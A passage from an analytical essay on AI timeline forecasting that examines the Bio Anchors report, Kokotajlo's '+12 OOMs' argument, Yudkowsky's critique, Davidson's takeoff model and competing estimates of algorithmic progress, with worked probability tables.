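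A defender of the anchor tried an intermediate level of detail for the environment. If simulating the neurons takes 10^25 FLOP per simulated second, using another 4 × 10^24 for the environment doesn't change the total much. Divided over the Earth's surface, that gives every 10-metre square about as much computing power as a high-end graphics card. This would probably be enough for large animals, but giving every worm its own graphics card would add about seven orders of magnitude. Nobody knows which of these worlds is detailed enough for intelligence to evolve in, and Ahuja and Schmidt gave up on the question after about fifteen hours.

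Erdil estimated the total from physics. He divided the energy the Earth receives from the Sun by the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, then greatly reduced the result because real organisms are far less efficient and most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution. He arrived at 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human brain or a human body and got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure. They also pointed out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so an energy budget for the real Earth may not cover a simulated one.

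Another objection is that we may have been lucky. Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, even if it failed on a million similar planets. Rerunning evolution might then take many attempts. Erdil used a model by Robin Hanson, in which life has to pass several very unlikely steps, to estimate that this could raise the ceiling by up to six orders of magnitude. It might also add nothing, because the unlikely steps in Hanson's model tend to be evenly spaced. That would put the last one about 300 million years ago, while Erdil argues that the abilities relevant to general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years.

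Raising the ceiling changes the forecast less than one might expect:

| Ceiling | Where it comes from | AGI in ten years, 3.6-fold growth | AGI in ten years, 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 FLOP | Cotra's estimate | 31% | 57% |
| 10^45 FLOP | Erdil's energy estimate | 25% | 47% |
| 10^47 FLOP | Cotra's estimate plus the largest correction for luck | 23% | 43% |
| 10^60 FLOP | Simulating every atom | 15% | 28% |

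Even the highest ceiling on compute only halves the probability. Switching between the two growth rates changes the probability about as much as adding nineteen orders of magnitude of compute for evolution.

Jennifer Lin's objection is more damaging, because it questions whether there is a ceiling at all. Evolution searched through an enormous variety of possible brains, whose wiring is more complicated than that of the neural networks of 2020. Signals in a brain run both forwards and backwards, and the wiring can change over an animal's lifetime. Lin argues that we don't know how to specify a set of designs that both contains a general intelligence and can be searched efficiently by a computer. Without such a set, a project with 10^41 FLOP might search the wrong designs and find nothing. She can imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking much longer than thirty years.

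A forecaster can allow for this by multiplying by the chance that the ceiling holds for anything like present methods. If that chance is only 50%, the 28% and 51% at the start fall to 14% and 26%, plus any chance of a new method arriving within the decade. This changes the estimates more than anything in the table except simulating every atom, and it does not involve orders of magnitude.

### What failure does

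Under the log-uniform prior, failing to build AGI with a given amount of compute raises the probability that the next order of magnitude will be enough. If the compute required must lie in one of twenty orders of magnitude, each starts with a 5% probability. If the first ten turn out to be too little, the remaining ten get 10% each. Similarly, if you are sure your keys are in one of twenty drawers, each empty drawer you open makes the keys more likely to be in the next.

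Laplace's rule and Davidson's variants of it work the opposite way, because they assume no ceiling and each failure is a sign that the task is hard. Suppose someone counts each order of magnitude above 10^23 as one trial and also starts at 5%. The two forecasters agree at the outset and then move apart:

| Orders of magnitude that have failed | Chance for the next: log-uniform | Log-uniform, with 20% above the ceiling | Laplace-type |
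|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 15 | 20% | 10% | 2.9% |
| 19 | 100% | 17% | 2.6% |

Suppose both forecasters started at 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and effective compute then grew 10.7-fold a year for six years without producing AGI. Given this same evidence, the log-uniform forecaster's probability of AGI within the next ten years rises from 51% to 75%, while the Laplace-type forecaster's falls from 35% to 29%.

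Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about whether the keys are in the chest. The third column is for someone who isn't sure. Each failure still raises the chance for the next order of magnitude, but more slowly, because it also raises the chance that the ceiling was wrong. That chance rises from 20% at the start to a third after ten failures and 83% after nineteen. So a log-uniform forecaster who never grows more doubtful about the ceiling is making quite a strong assumption, which raises the near-term probability more with every year that passes without AGI.

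### Twelve more orders of magnitude

One way to support a ceiling without relying on evolution is to ask what people could build with a specific, enormous amount of compute. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagines a fairy who makes computers a trillion times faster in 2016. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude.) DeepMind really used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. In the imagined five years after the speedup, it uses 10^35 FLOP instead, and OpenAI increases the compute for GPT-3 by the same factor.

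Kokotajlo describes several things that people might build in this world, including a network the size of a human brain trained on thousands of video games, a vastly larger language model and a rerun of evolution. He then asks how likely it is that some sort of TAI would result, and his own answer is about 80% to 90%. Cotra's distribution for the compute required, given the knowledge of 2020, gives 50%. Kokotajlo calculates that if you keep the shape of her distribution but raise the total within twelve orders of magnitude to 80%, the median date for TAI moves to the late 2030s.

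A group of reviewers thought the argument depended on getting a trillion times more compute soon. Kokotajlo replied that he did not expect this. He argued that if twelve orders of magnitude more compute (a trillion times) would very probably be enough, then six are more likely to be enough than one would otherwise think. Six might be within reach by about 2030.

One reviewer thought this didn't follow, because showing that you could make something for 10^12 dollars is no reason to become more confident that you could make it for 10^6. The examples all seemed to need close to the full trillionfold increase in compute, so they supported a high probability only near that level.

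Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Suppose you hear that someone is building a bridge near his home town, and your guesses about the steel it needs range from 10^2 to 10^9 tons. Then you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You would spread the probability from the top of your range over all the remaining amounts, in proportion to the probability each already had, rather than moving it all to the largest of them. The small amounts would therefore become more likely too.

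Another participant in the discussion used two coins to show that this can go wrong. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 when the second coin lands heads and 3 when it lands tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you then see that the second coin landed heads, you can rule out a score of 3. Scaling up the remaining chances would give 67% for a score of 1 and 33% for a score of 2, but the right answer is 50% for each, because the coins are independent.

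In the AI case, suppose you think a small increase in compute would be enough only if some surprising combination of techniques worked. Evidence that straightforward scaling would eventually be enough doesn't bear on whether that combination works, so the probability it shifts should mostly go to the middle of the range. The objector said his credence in the lowest part of the range had risen only slightly. He expected the right answer to lie between scaling up the probabilities across the range and leaving the low end unchanged.

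Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on six orders of magnitude or fewer and 50% on twelve or fewer, and Kokotajlo persuades them to raise the 50% to 80%. If all the probabilities up to twelve rise in proportion, the 20% becomes 32%. If all the added probability goes between six and twelve, the 20% doesn't change. The objector is right about the logic, but in this example the objection lowers the probability of six or fewer by at most twelve percentage points.

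Kokotajlo also had an argument that doesn't depend on how people update. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough, but only a 20% chance that six would be, has put 60% on the range from seven to twelve. That leaves only 20% for everything higher, so the curve has to drop steeply just past twelve. Kokotajlo doubts that anyone knows enough to be very confident that eleven is so much more likely than thirteen to be the right number. His argument only requires the curve to be fairly smooth, not an even spread, which would put 40% on the first six.

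This works only for people who accept the 80%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about AI risk, went through the same exercise for AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation. He gave 35% to scaled-up versions of current language and image models. If those failed, he gave 40% to longer and more varied training like the video-game example, and if that failed too, 10% to everything else. Together, these give 65% for a trillionfold increase. He put 25% on 10^29 FLOP or less and, after deducting for the engineering and organisation such a project would need, arrived at about 20% by 2030.

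Kokotajlo agreed that someone with a lower total probability at twelve orders of magnitude could reasonably put relatively little on six. He added that, for making decisions, Carlsmith's 20% was not much different from his own 50%. Carlsmith thought the difference could well matter.

### Would the same reasoning have misled people earlier?

Carlsmith worried that the exercise relied partly on a trillion sounding like a lot, and he wondered what people would have concluded from it in earlier decades. If forecasters in 1980 could have imagined a trillion times more compute and inferred short timelines from it, the method would be worthless.

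Kokotajlo replied that forecasters before about 2010 would have had no scaling trends to extrapolate. He thought AI experts in 2010 would have said that his enormous language model probably couldn't even write grammatical English. Compute was also growing much more slowly then, so even someone who was 80% sure that twelve more orders of magnitude would be enough would have expected only one or two per decade, whereas Kokotajlo expected five or six. In the 2020s, training runs and networks were also reaching sizes comparable to the human brain, which was a separate reason to expect something unusual.

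His point about growth also holds for the plain log-uniform prior. On Davidson's figures, the largest training run grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. If a forecaster in 1956 had known Cotra's figure of 10^41, they would have had about 36 orders of magnitude to cover. With compute growing by one or two orders of magnitude per decade, an even spread gives AGI a 3% to 6% chance in each of the first few decades, so it avoids the problem Laplace's rule had with 1956. It also gives AGI a 50% chance by 2020, so its absence by then would not have been very surprising.

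The reply about scaling trends is harder to use in defence of the broad-uncertainty argument. If the exercise gives a high probability only once people have seen models improve with size, then the high probability comes from the evidence of that improvement. Kokotajlo more or less accepts this. He said that *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* left the power of his imagined systems to the reader's intuition, and that the real arguments came from extending the observed trends. He added that he had not yet spelled out those arguments to his own satisfaction. He could also imagine the method starting to give short timelines as early as 2015.

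## Did the Bio Anchors forecast assume its conclusion, and which way was it wrong?

The even spread over orders of magnitude is a simplified version of a more careful forecast in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors. The report gives some amounts of compute more probability than others, and it forecasts hardware, software and spending separately. Karnofsky called its method the biggest input to his view of timelines, apart from trust in other people. If the report assumed its conclusion, the mistake probably carried over to a lot of other forecasts.

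In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) presented the Bio Anchors report as work in progress. She asked readers not to share its main charts on social media, because the conclusions weren't Open Philanthropy's institutional view and might contain errors.

### From a brain to a date

Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used six anchors, biological quantities that might indicate the answer. The computation in a human lifetime marks the low end of the range, and the computation in all of animal evolution marks the high end. Another anchor uses the size of the human genome to guess how large the model has to be.

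The other three start from the brain and receive most of the weight. They assume that TAI needs a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, which *Biological Anchors* puts at 10^15 FLOP. The computation needed to train this network depends on how long each training example lasts. A prediction of the next word in a text can be checked immediately, but a model that runs a company might have to make decisions for a year before anyone can tell whether they were good.

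The compute estimate depends heavily on how long each training example lasts. Yudkowsky's dialogue describes Cotra's training process as 10^13 rounds of learning. To simplify, suppose each round uses one example and the model runs at 10^15 FLOP per second. Training then takes 10^28 FLOP if an example lasts one second, about 10^33 if it lasts a day, and about 3 × 10^35 if it lasts a year. Cotra didn't know which length was right, so she made short, medium and long examples into separate anchors.

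She gave these three 20%, 30% and 15% of the weight. The genome and evolution anchors got 10% each, and the lifetime anchor got 5%. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low.

Next she forecast how fast effective compute would grow, which depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper, how much companies will spend on their largest training run, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Her probability of TAI by a given year is the share of her requirements distribution that lies below the largest run anyone could afford that year.

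With Cotra's preferred inputs, the forecast reaches 18% by 2036 and 50% around 2050. Her conservative inputs give 2% by 2036, and her aggressive inputs give 45%. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, later rounds the main result to about 15% by 2036. The gap between 2% and 45% is big enough to change almost anyone's plans. Cotra reported the range openly and released the model so readers could try their own numbers.

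The forecast also depends on how she combined the anchors. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* presents an April 2020 review by the economist David Roodman, whose main criticism was of this ecumenical approach. Suppose one anchor puts the requirement at 10^30 FLOP and another at 10^40, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If they are rival theories and the forecaster thinks each equally likely to be right, there is a 25% chance that 10^30 FLOP will be enough. If they are independent measurements of the same thing, like readings from two thermometers, the usual method merges them into one narrower curve centred on 10^35, and the chance that 10^30 is enough falls below 1%.

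Cotra treated her anchors as rival theories. That seems right, since estimates based on a brain-sized network and on a billion years of evolution measure different things. But this puts more probability on small amounts of compute, and therefore on early dates, than merging the anchors would.

### How much depends on Moore's Law?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thought that all this machinery mostly restated a single assumption, that Moore's Law would continue. (He meant the long trend of computing getting rapidly cheaper.) If it does continue, there will eventually be enough compute for AGI, even by some absurdly wasteful method. The model's probability of TAI by 2100 does depend heavily on how much further hardware can improve:

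| Further improvement in hardware | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| About 900-fold | 52% |
| About 9-million-fold | 78% |
| Unlimited | 88% |

The programmer Dan Luu used some of these figures in a long review of futurists' track records, but initially got one wrong. He wrote that six times more computing power would raise the probability from 34% to 52%, which would be a bizarre result for a model whose guesses span twenty orders of magnitude. Christiano worked out that the sixfold improvement came on top of an earlier 144-fold one, so the whole step was 864-fold.

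Luu corrected the number and called the mistake fairly major, but he didn't change his conclusion. He thought that when one guessed number determines most of a model's result, people should trust that result less than a direct guess, because the model makes the guess look more certain than it is.

Christiano replied that the table looks about as it should. Going from 34% to 78% takes seven orders of magnitude, so each one adds about six percentage points, close to the five that an even spread over twenty orders of magnitude would give. He also argued that the hardware limits were not arbitrary, because physics constrains them from above and ordinary technological progress from below.

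Both sides were talking about 2100, though, and the limit on hardware has almost no effect on the next ten or twenty years. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would fall 256-fold in sixteen years, so even the 900-fold limit would make no difference before 2036. Luu may be right that the long-run figure depends on a guess about chips, but that guess can't explain the near-term probability.

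Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten revisited the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He never quite understood the Moore's Law objection. The forecast also assumes that no meteor hits the Earth first, he says, and it is still useful once you grant the assumption. He was more impressed by nostalgebraist's complaint, made almost as an aside, that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things, since she admitted that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

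### Moravec's computers arrived on time

Yudkowsky's objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* would apply even if every growth rate were right. His main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec estimated from the retina that the whole brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, then extended the trend in computing power to predict when supercomputers would match it. They did so in 2008, almost exactly when he expected, but strong AI didn't follow.

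Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. A graph can help with the first, but the second is much harder to measure, and we know almost nothing about the third. He compares this to a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, you couldn't use it to date the end of the world without knowing the current minimum.

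Cotra's model improves on Moravec's by including the computation needed to train a brain-sized system as well as to run one. Yudkowsky thinks it repeats Moravec's mistake with more parameters. He points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict AGI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts. Brains, evolution and AI researchers use computation so differently that he sees no reason to estimate how much one will need from how much another used.

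Karnofsky answers the power analogy in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* by listing what would make him take it seriously. AI performance would have to improve systematically as systems used more power for computation. Systems would also have to show insect-like abilities at around an insect's power use, and start to succeed at vision and speech as their power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thinks something like this is true of computation, which is why he considers computation informative.

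This is a good reply to the claim that biological computation is irrelevant. It supports a rough link between compute and ability, but it doesn't determine Yudkowsky's third quantity. Someone who accepts all of it could still think that getting from impressive to transformative AI will need a hundred million times more compute than a brain comparison suggests.

Yudkowsky also found Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 suspicious because it fit Platt's Law. This law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is the half-joking observation that people always predict strong AI about thirty years ahead. Karnofsky doubted that past forecasts follow it. Someone posted a regression under his reply in which the trend line gave a gap of more than thirty years, though the median gap was 25 years after dropping every forecast beyond 2100. Karnofsky's own median was forty years away, and he knew several people who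 had read the same report and had medians of fifteen years or less.

Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 guess of 2010–2020, made when most people thought AI was nowhere close. He argued that the guess should impress anyone who expects TAI around 2060, as he did, and should look even better to someone with Yudkowsky's shorter timelines. But this defense judges one forecast by another, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts both.

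### A bound or a best guess?

Yudkowsky expected researchers to reach AGI by a route that isn't in Cotra's model. Karnofsky's soft upper bound allows for this, because by the time anyone can afford the route in her model, somebody will probably have built TAI that way or by a cheaper route. On this view, Yudkowsky's confidence in new methods is a reason to expect TAI sooner than the model predicts.

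Cotra agreed that her numbers should in principle be underestimates, but she treated them as a central estimate because other considerations pushed in the opposite direction. One was that compute might not be enough by itself. She expected the model to overstate the chance of TAI in the very short term, such as by 2025, because a project that could afford the compute might still lack data or have to wait for safety testing and regulators. For dates like 2075, she expected it to understate the chance, since researchers would probably have found another route by then.

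So the bounding argument is weakest for short timelines. It gives people a reason not to dismiss TAI this century, but estimating the probability for the next decade also requires knowing how long everything besides compute will take.

The other consideration was the burden of proof. Karnofsky writes that he and, to a lesser extent, Cotra tend to move their forecasts later because a claim this strange needs strong evidence. One commenter accepted this rule for predicting the date, but thought that when deciding what to do, the burden should fall on people who want to do nothing, because it's easy to keep putting off preparations if TAI is more than a generation away. Whichever rule is better, Cotra and Karnofsky's adjustment towards later dates had little to do with evidence about AI.

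### Checking the growth rates

In 2023 Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that also allowed AI to speed up AI research, which moved the median for AGI from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years. Alexander reports the results in his retrospective and applies them to Cotra's model too, since most of the criticisms fit both.

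Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold, the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and a 3-fold gain from better algorithms. They did well on hardware prices and on how much companies would be willing to spend, which in 2020 meant foreseeing the huge data centres of the following years. They did not account for longer training runs. Their big mistake was to expect algorithms to improve by 30% a year when they improved by 200%.

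To see how much each error matters, suppose TAI needs twelve more orders of magnitude of effective compute than the largest run of 2020, which is about the distance Alexander has in mind. The waiting time is then a matter of division:

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
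| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

The author calculated the two middle rows from Alexander's figures. Cotra's own median is later than the 22 years in the top row would suggest, because spending in her model grows more slowly after an initial surge. Correcting the figure for algorithmic progress alone removes almost all of the error. When Crox put all the new numbers into Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

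Cotra's main source for the 30% was the OpenAI finding on ImageNet that Davidson also used, in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Software for linear programming, a standard kind of optimization problem, had improved slightly faster over a longer period. A broader set of examples gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then deliberately assumed slower progress than her main source showed. Researchers can measure the compute needed for a narrow test like ImageNet and work directly on reducing it, but they can't do this for TAI. TAI might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would reasonably adjust in the other direction.

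Her caution explains only part of the error. Even with the ImageNet rate unadjusted, effective compute would have grown about 4.7-fold a year, less than half the real figure. The larger problem was the choice of test. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. It is slow where researchers have already made the easy improvements and much faster at the frontier.

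The important errors in Bio Anchors all made TAI look further away, and where Cotra used her own discretion on algorithms, she made the forecast later than her data suggested. This is about as strong as evidence from a single report could be against a deliberate tilt towards early dates.

### Single numbers for uncertain rates

Cotra was very uncertain about how much compute TAI would need, but each version of her model used fixed forecasts for how fast compute would grow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noticed this in 2022. He thought the model was overconfident because it treated quantities like the rate of algorithmic progress as single values instead of distributions that could change over time. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she expected, although he had two more years of data. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report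 on AI timelines* (2022) made a similar point, and its author doubted that the report should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

A calculation with the twelve orders of magnitude shows the problem. If effective compute grows exactly 3.6-fold a year, TAI arrives after 22 years and has no chance of arriving within fifteen. If the forecaster instead thinks 2-fold, 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth are equally likely, the wait is 40, 22 or 12 years. The median wait is still 22 years, but the chance of TAI within fifteen years has risen from zero to a third.

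In this case, being less certain raises the near-term probability, as the broad-uncertainty argument predicts, but it does so because the forecaster has identified a particular quantity that could easily be much higher than expected. The same change also puts a third of the probability on a forty-year wait. If the slower rates had seemed much more likely than the fast one, the forecast would have widened mostly toward later dates.

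Cotra tried to show how much her inputs mattered by publishing the variants and letting readers change the numbers. But her model gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as the median forecast made in early 2026. Alexander thinks a formal analysis, with a distribution for each growth rate, might have shown her that algorithmic progress was the input to worry about.

### Faster growth, same finish line

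Alexander describes Bio Anchors as about twenty years too late and says that Crox's 2030 fits the current mood. He is comparing the forecast with what people expect, since TAI has not yet arrived. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, goes further and says that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right. This is fair about the growth rates, but it is too early to judge the date. If TAI arrives in 2050, Cotra's median will have been very accurate, because she will have underestimated both the distance to TAI and the speed of progress, and the two errors will have offset each other.

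Crox corrected only the growth rate. If TAI needs eighteen orders of magnitude more compute instead of twelve, 10.7-fold annual growth gets there in 2037 instead of 2032. If no amount of compute is enough with anything like present methods, growth doesn't help. The new inputs move the forecast much earlier without testing the premise that enough compute produces TAI.

Alexander has some evidence for that premise. AI has improved a great deal since 2020, and much of the improvement came from larger training runs and algorithms that made better use of them. He also found that the estimates barely change if you remove the strange anchors and keep only a brain-sized model that has to plan over hours or days, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

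*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* compares this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth while allowing a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of aliens bringing advanced technology. The two absurd scenarios might cancel out, but you would still wonder about the rest of the forecast. The essay grants that multiplying rough guesses often works, since five guesses that are each off by a factor of two will typically give an answer within a factor of five. But this fails if even one guess has no connection to the quantity being estimated, which the author thinks is true of the guess about computation in ancient worms.

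The comparison is unkind, but it points to a real weakness. Cancelling out protects the median much better than the near-term probability, which in 2020 came mostly from the low end of the compute requirements. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest runs of 2026 are worth about 5 × 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is far above the 10^24 FLOP in a human lifetime and also above the 10^28 in the simplified calculation with one-second examples, but neither amount was enough for TAI. A forecaster who updates the growth rate should also account for these failures, which are a reason to move at least some probability towards larger requirements.

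The two essays also disagree about whether a new method has overtaken the old ones. Since about 2024, developers have improved their models by giving them more test-time compute, which lets them work longer on each question before answering. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* treats this as the kind of change Yudkowsky expected. GPT-5 probably took at most ten times more training compute than GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times more than the last. Alexander thinks the change was too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter who sided with him added that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

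A discovery is unlikely to settle this argument, because the framework can describe almost any breakthrough once it has happened. If someone finds a way to do the same work with a thousandth of the computation, that counts as three orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress. But Cotra couldn't have used the framework in 2020 to predict how many such breakthroughs there would be, which is roughly what Yudkowsky said about the second of his three quantities.

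Bio Anchors did assume a large part of its conclusion, though not the early part. Cotra gave only a 10% probability to all her anchors being too low, and in the other 90% she assumed TAI would be possible as soon as someone could afford the compute. She stated this openly and warned that the forecast would be least reliable in the near term. Karnofsky, who found the method very useful, also conceded that it treats compute as the only major obstacle.

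## Is compute what limits progress?

A forecast that dates TAI by when somebody can afford enough compute assumes that compute has driven progress so far, that it will keep growing quickly, and that enough of it suffices for TAI. The evidence for the first claim is good, but it is easily mistaken for evidence for the other two.

Epoch AI scores models on a common scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch's data to relate models' scores to their training compute. Their figure implies that a tenfold increase in compute goes with about 15 more points, and this gain has been roughly constant over many orders of magnitude. For comparison, Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

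But the other inputs were growing too. While training compute rose four- to fivefold a year, the leading AI companies doubled or tripled their staff annually and started spending billions on data. When all the inputs grow together, progress will correlate with each of them, including any that would have achieved little alone.

### Ten times the compute, 1.8 times the output

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. Suppose research output depends equally on compute, K, and one other input, L, which could be researchers or data:

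output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and the lower ρ is, the harder it is to substitute one for the other. If both inputs start at one unit, output is also 1. With ρ = −1, raising compute to 10 makes the bracket ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 1 = 0.55, so output rises to 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

| ρ | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with a million times the compute |
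|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 500,000 |
| 0 (as a limit) | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| −1.25 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If both inputs rise tenfold, output rises tenfold in every row. We therefore can't work out which row is correct from a period in which everything grew together, even though the effect of increasing compute alone differs enormously between rows.

Inputs other than compute could limit progress. One is data, which now includes training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and gets a score. Another is researchers with the judgement to pick promising problems. Feedback from the real world could also be scarce, since checking a business strategy takes longer than checking a computer program.

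Experiments are a harder case because they use compute too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model. A company could have plenty of compute for one large run but too little for the experiments that help it decide what to train. The same paper reports an inconclusive attempt to measure how well researchers and experimental compute can replace each other.

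### Tasks in order of difficulty

Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff includes bottlenecks of this kind. He assumes that, with 2022 algorithms, 10^36 FLOP would be enough to train an AI that can do all the cognitive work people were paid to do that year, and that 10^32 would be enough for the easiest fifth of that work. In the model, AI takes over a task when the largest training run passes the task's threshold, and the people who did it move immediately to tasks that AI can't do yet.

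In Davidson's model, once AI can do 6% of cognitive work, investors notice and spend much more. Automation also speeds up research on chips and software, though the model accounts for discoveries getting harder to find. With Davidson's best guesses as inputs, AI can do 20% of cognitive work by about 2036 and all of it by 2040, three years before the model's median date for full automation.

In this model, the need for human labour can slow progress for a while, but growth in effective compute eventually removes that need. If a task requires data that nobody has collected, the model can represent this requirement only as a higher FLOP threshold.

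A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum went through the model's code and found a strange consequence of how it sets those thresholds. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, but leaves the threshold for the easiest 20% alone:

| Share of cognitive work | Davidson's best guess, FLOP | Hardest tasks a thousand times harder, FLOP |
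|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

Automating the easiest 5% of the work now takes less than a tenth as much compute, only because the code stretches the whole curve at once. This brings the surge in investment forward by about two and a half years. The critic rewrote the code to keep thresholds below 20% fixed, which leaves the date of the surge unchanged and lengthens the period between 20% and full automation from 8.6 years to 11.

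The correction doesn't always make forecasts later. If a clever trick could take AI from doing 20% of the work to doing all of it, AGI arrives 3.4 years sooner in the rewritten model, compared with a little over one year sooner in the original.

The critic's more general complaint is that Davidson's model treats its inputs as independent when they are probably related. Davidson concluded that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI comes earlier, because partial automation starts sooner and speeds up the rest. But obstacles that slow the takeoff may also make the remaining human work harder to replace. When the critic widened the gap between 20% and full automation from 10^4 to 10^7, lowered ρ in research from Davidson's −0.5 to −1.25, and removed the option of trading training compute for running compute, AGI came later rather than earlier.

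Davidson openly assumed that enough compute suffices, and he published the model so people could change it. The shape of the thresholds was much harder to notice. Readers who changed the headline inputs could move the early dates without meaning to.

### A measure that can't disappoint

Davidson and Cotra both measure progress in effective compute, but researchers usually can't observe the algorithmic part of it directly. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers typically estimate how much of a capability gain comes from extra compute, then attribute the rest to algorithms.

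By this method, a company that improves its model with better data or better researchers has raised its effective compute, even if it uses no more computing power. The claim that effective compute limits progress is then true whatever happens. It can be wrong only if a forecaster predicts the algorithmic part of effective compute in advance or counts only physical compute.

There is already some evidence against the claim that compute limits progress, if compute means the physical amount used. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho notes that GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute, though the two came out only a month apart. He also observes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data probably explains.

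If forecasters have to predict algorithmic progress, they need to know how fast it is, and estimates differ widely. An influential 2024 paper that Ho co-wrote found that the compute needed for a given result fell about threefold a year, and a 2025 successor put it at sixfold. Ho's own guess, which includes the training after the initial run, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Hans Gundlach of MIT, holding the data and model size fixed, gets only 1.6-fold in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. The highest estimates are in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), whose two main methods give 16-fold and roughly 60-fold.

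To see how much this matters, take the even spread over twenty orders of magnitude from earlier and suppose physical compute doesn't grow at all:

| Yearly gain from better software | Orders of magnitude in ten years | AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.0 | 10% |
| 3-fold | 4.8 | 24% |
| 6-fold | 7.8 | 39% |
| 10-fold | 10 | 50% |
| 16-fold | 12.0 | 60% |
| 60-fold | 17.8 | 89% |

Forecasts shouldn't include the bottom two rows, because MIRI's figures measure how quickly other developers catch up with a result that somebody has already achieved. Catching up is easier because the follower knows the result is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, neither of which helps the company in front. DistilBERT, an early example of this kind of training, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

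Commenters also disputed the method. In the results accompanying *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the yearly gain ranges from twofold at one capability level to 30,000-fold at another. One commenter objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, distorted the results. The author removed them, which lowered the 60× estimate to 44× and left the 16× estimate unchanged, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The range is still too wide to put much weight on a single number. The author's overall guess for the next year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

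Even without the catch-up figures, the ten-year probability ranges from 10% to 50%. A forecaster who reports only the total growth of effective compute hides an assumption in the sense defined earlier, because readers can't see how much of the early date comes from software or whether anything supports that part.

### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

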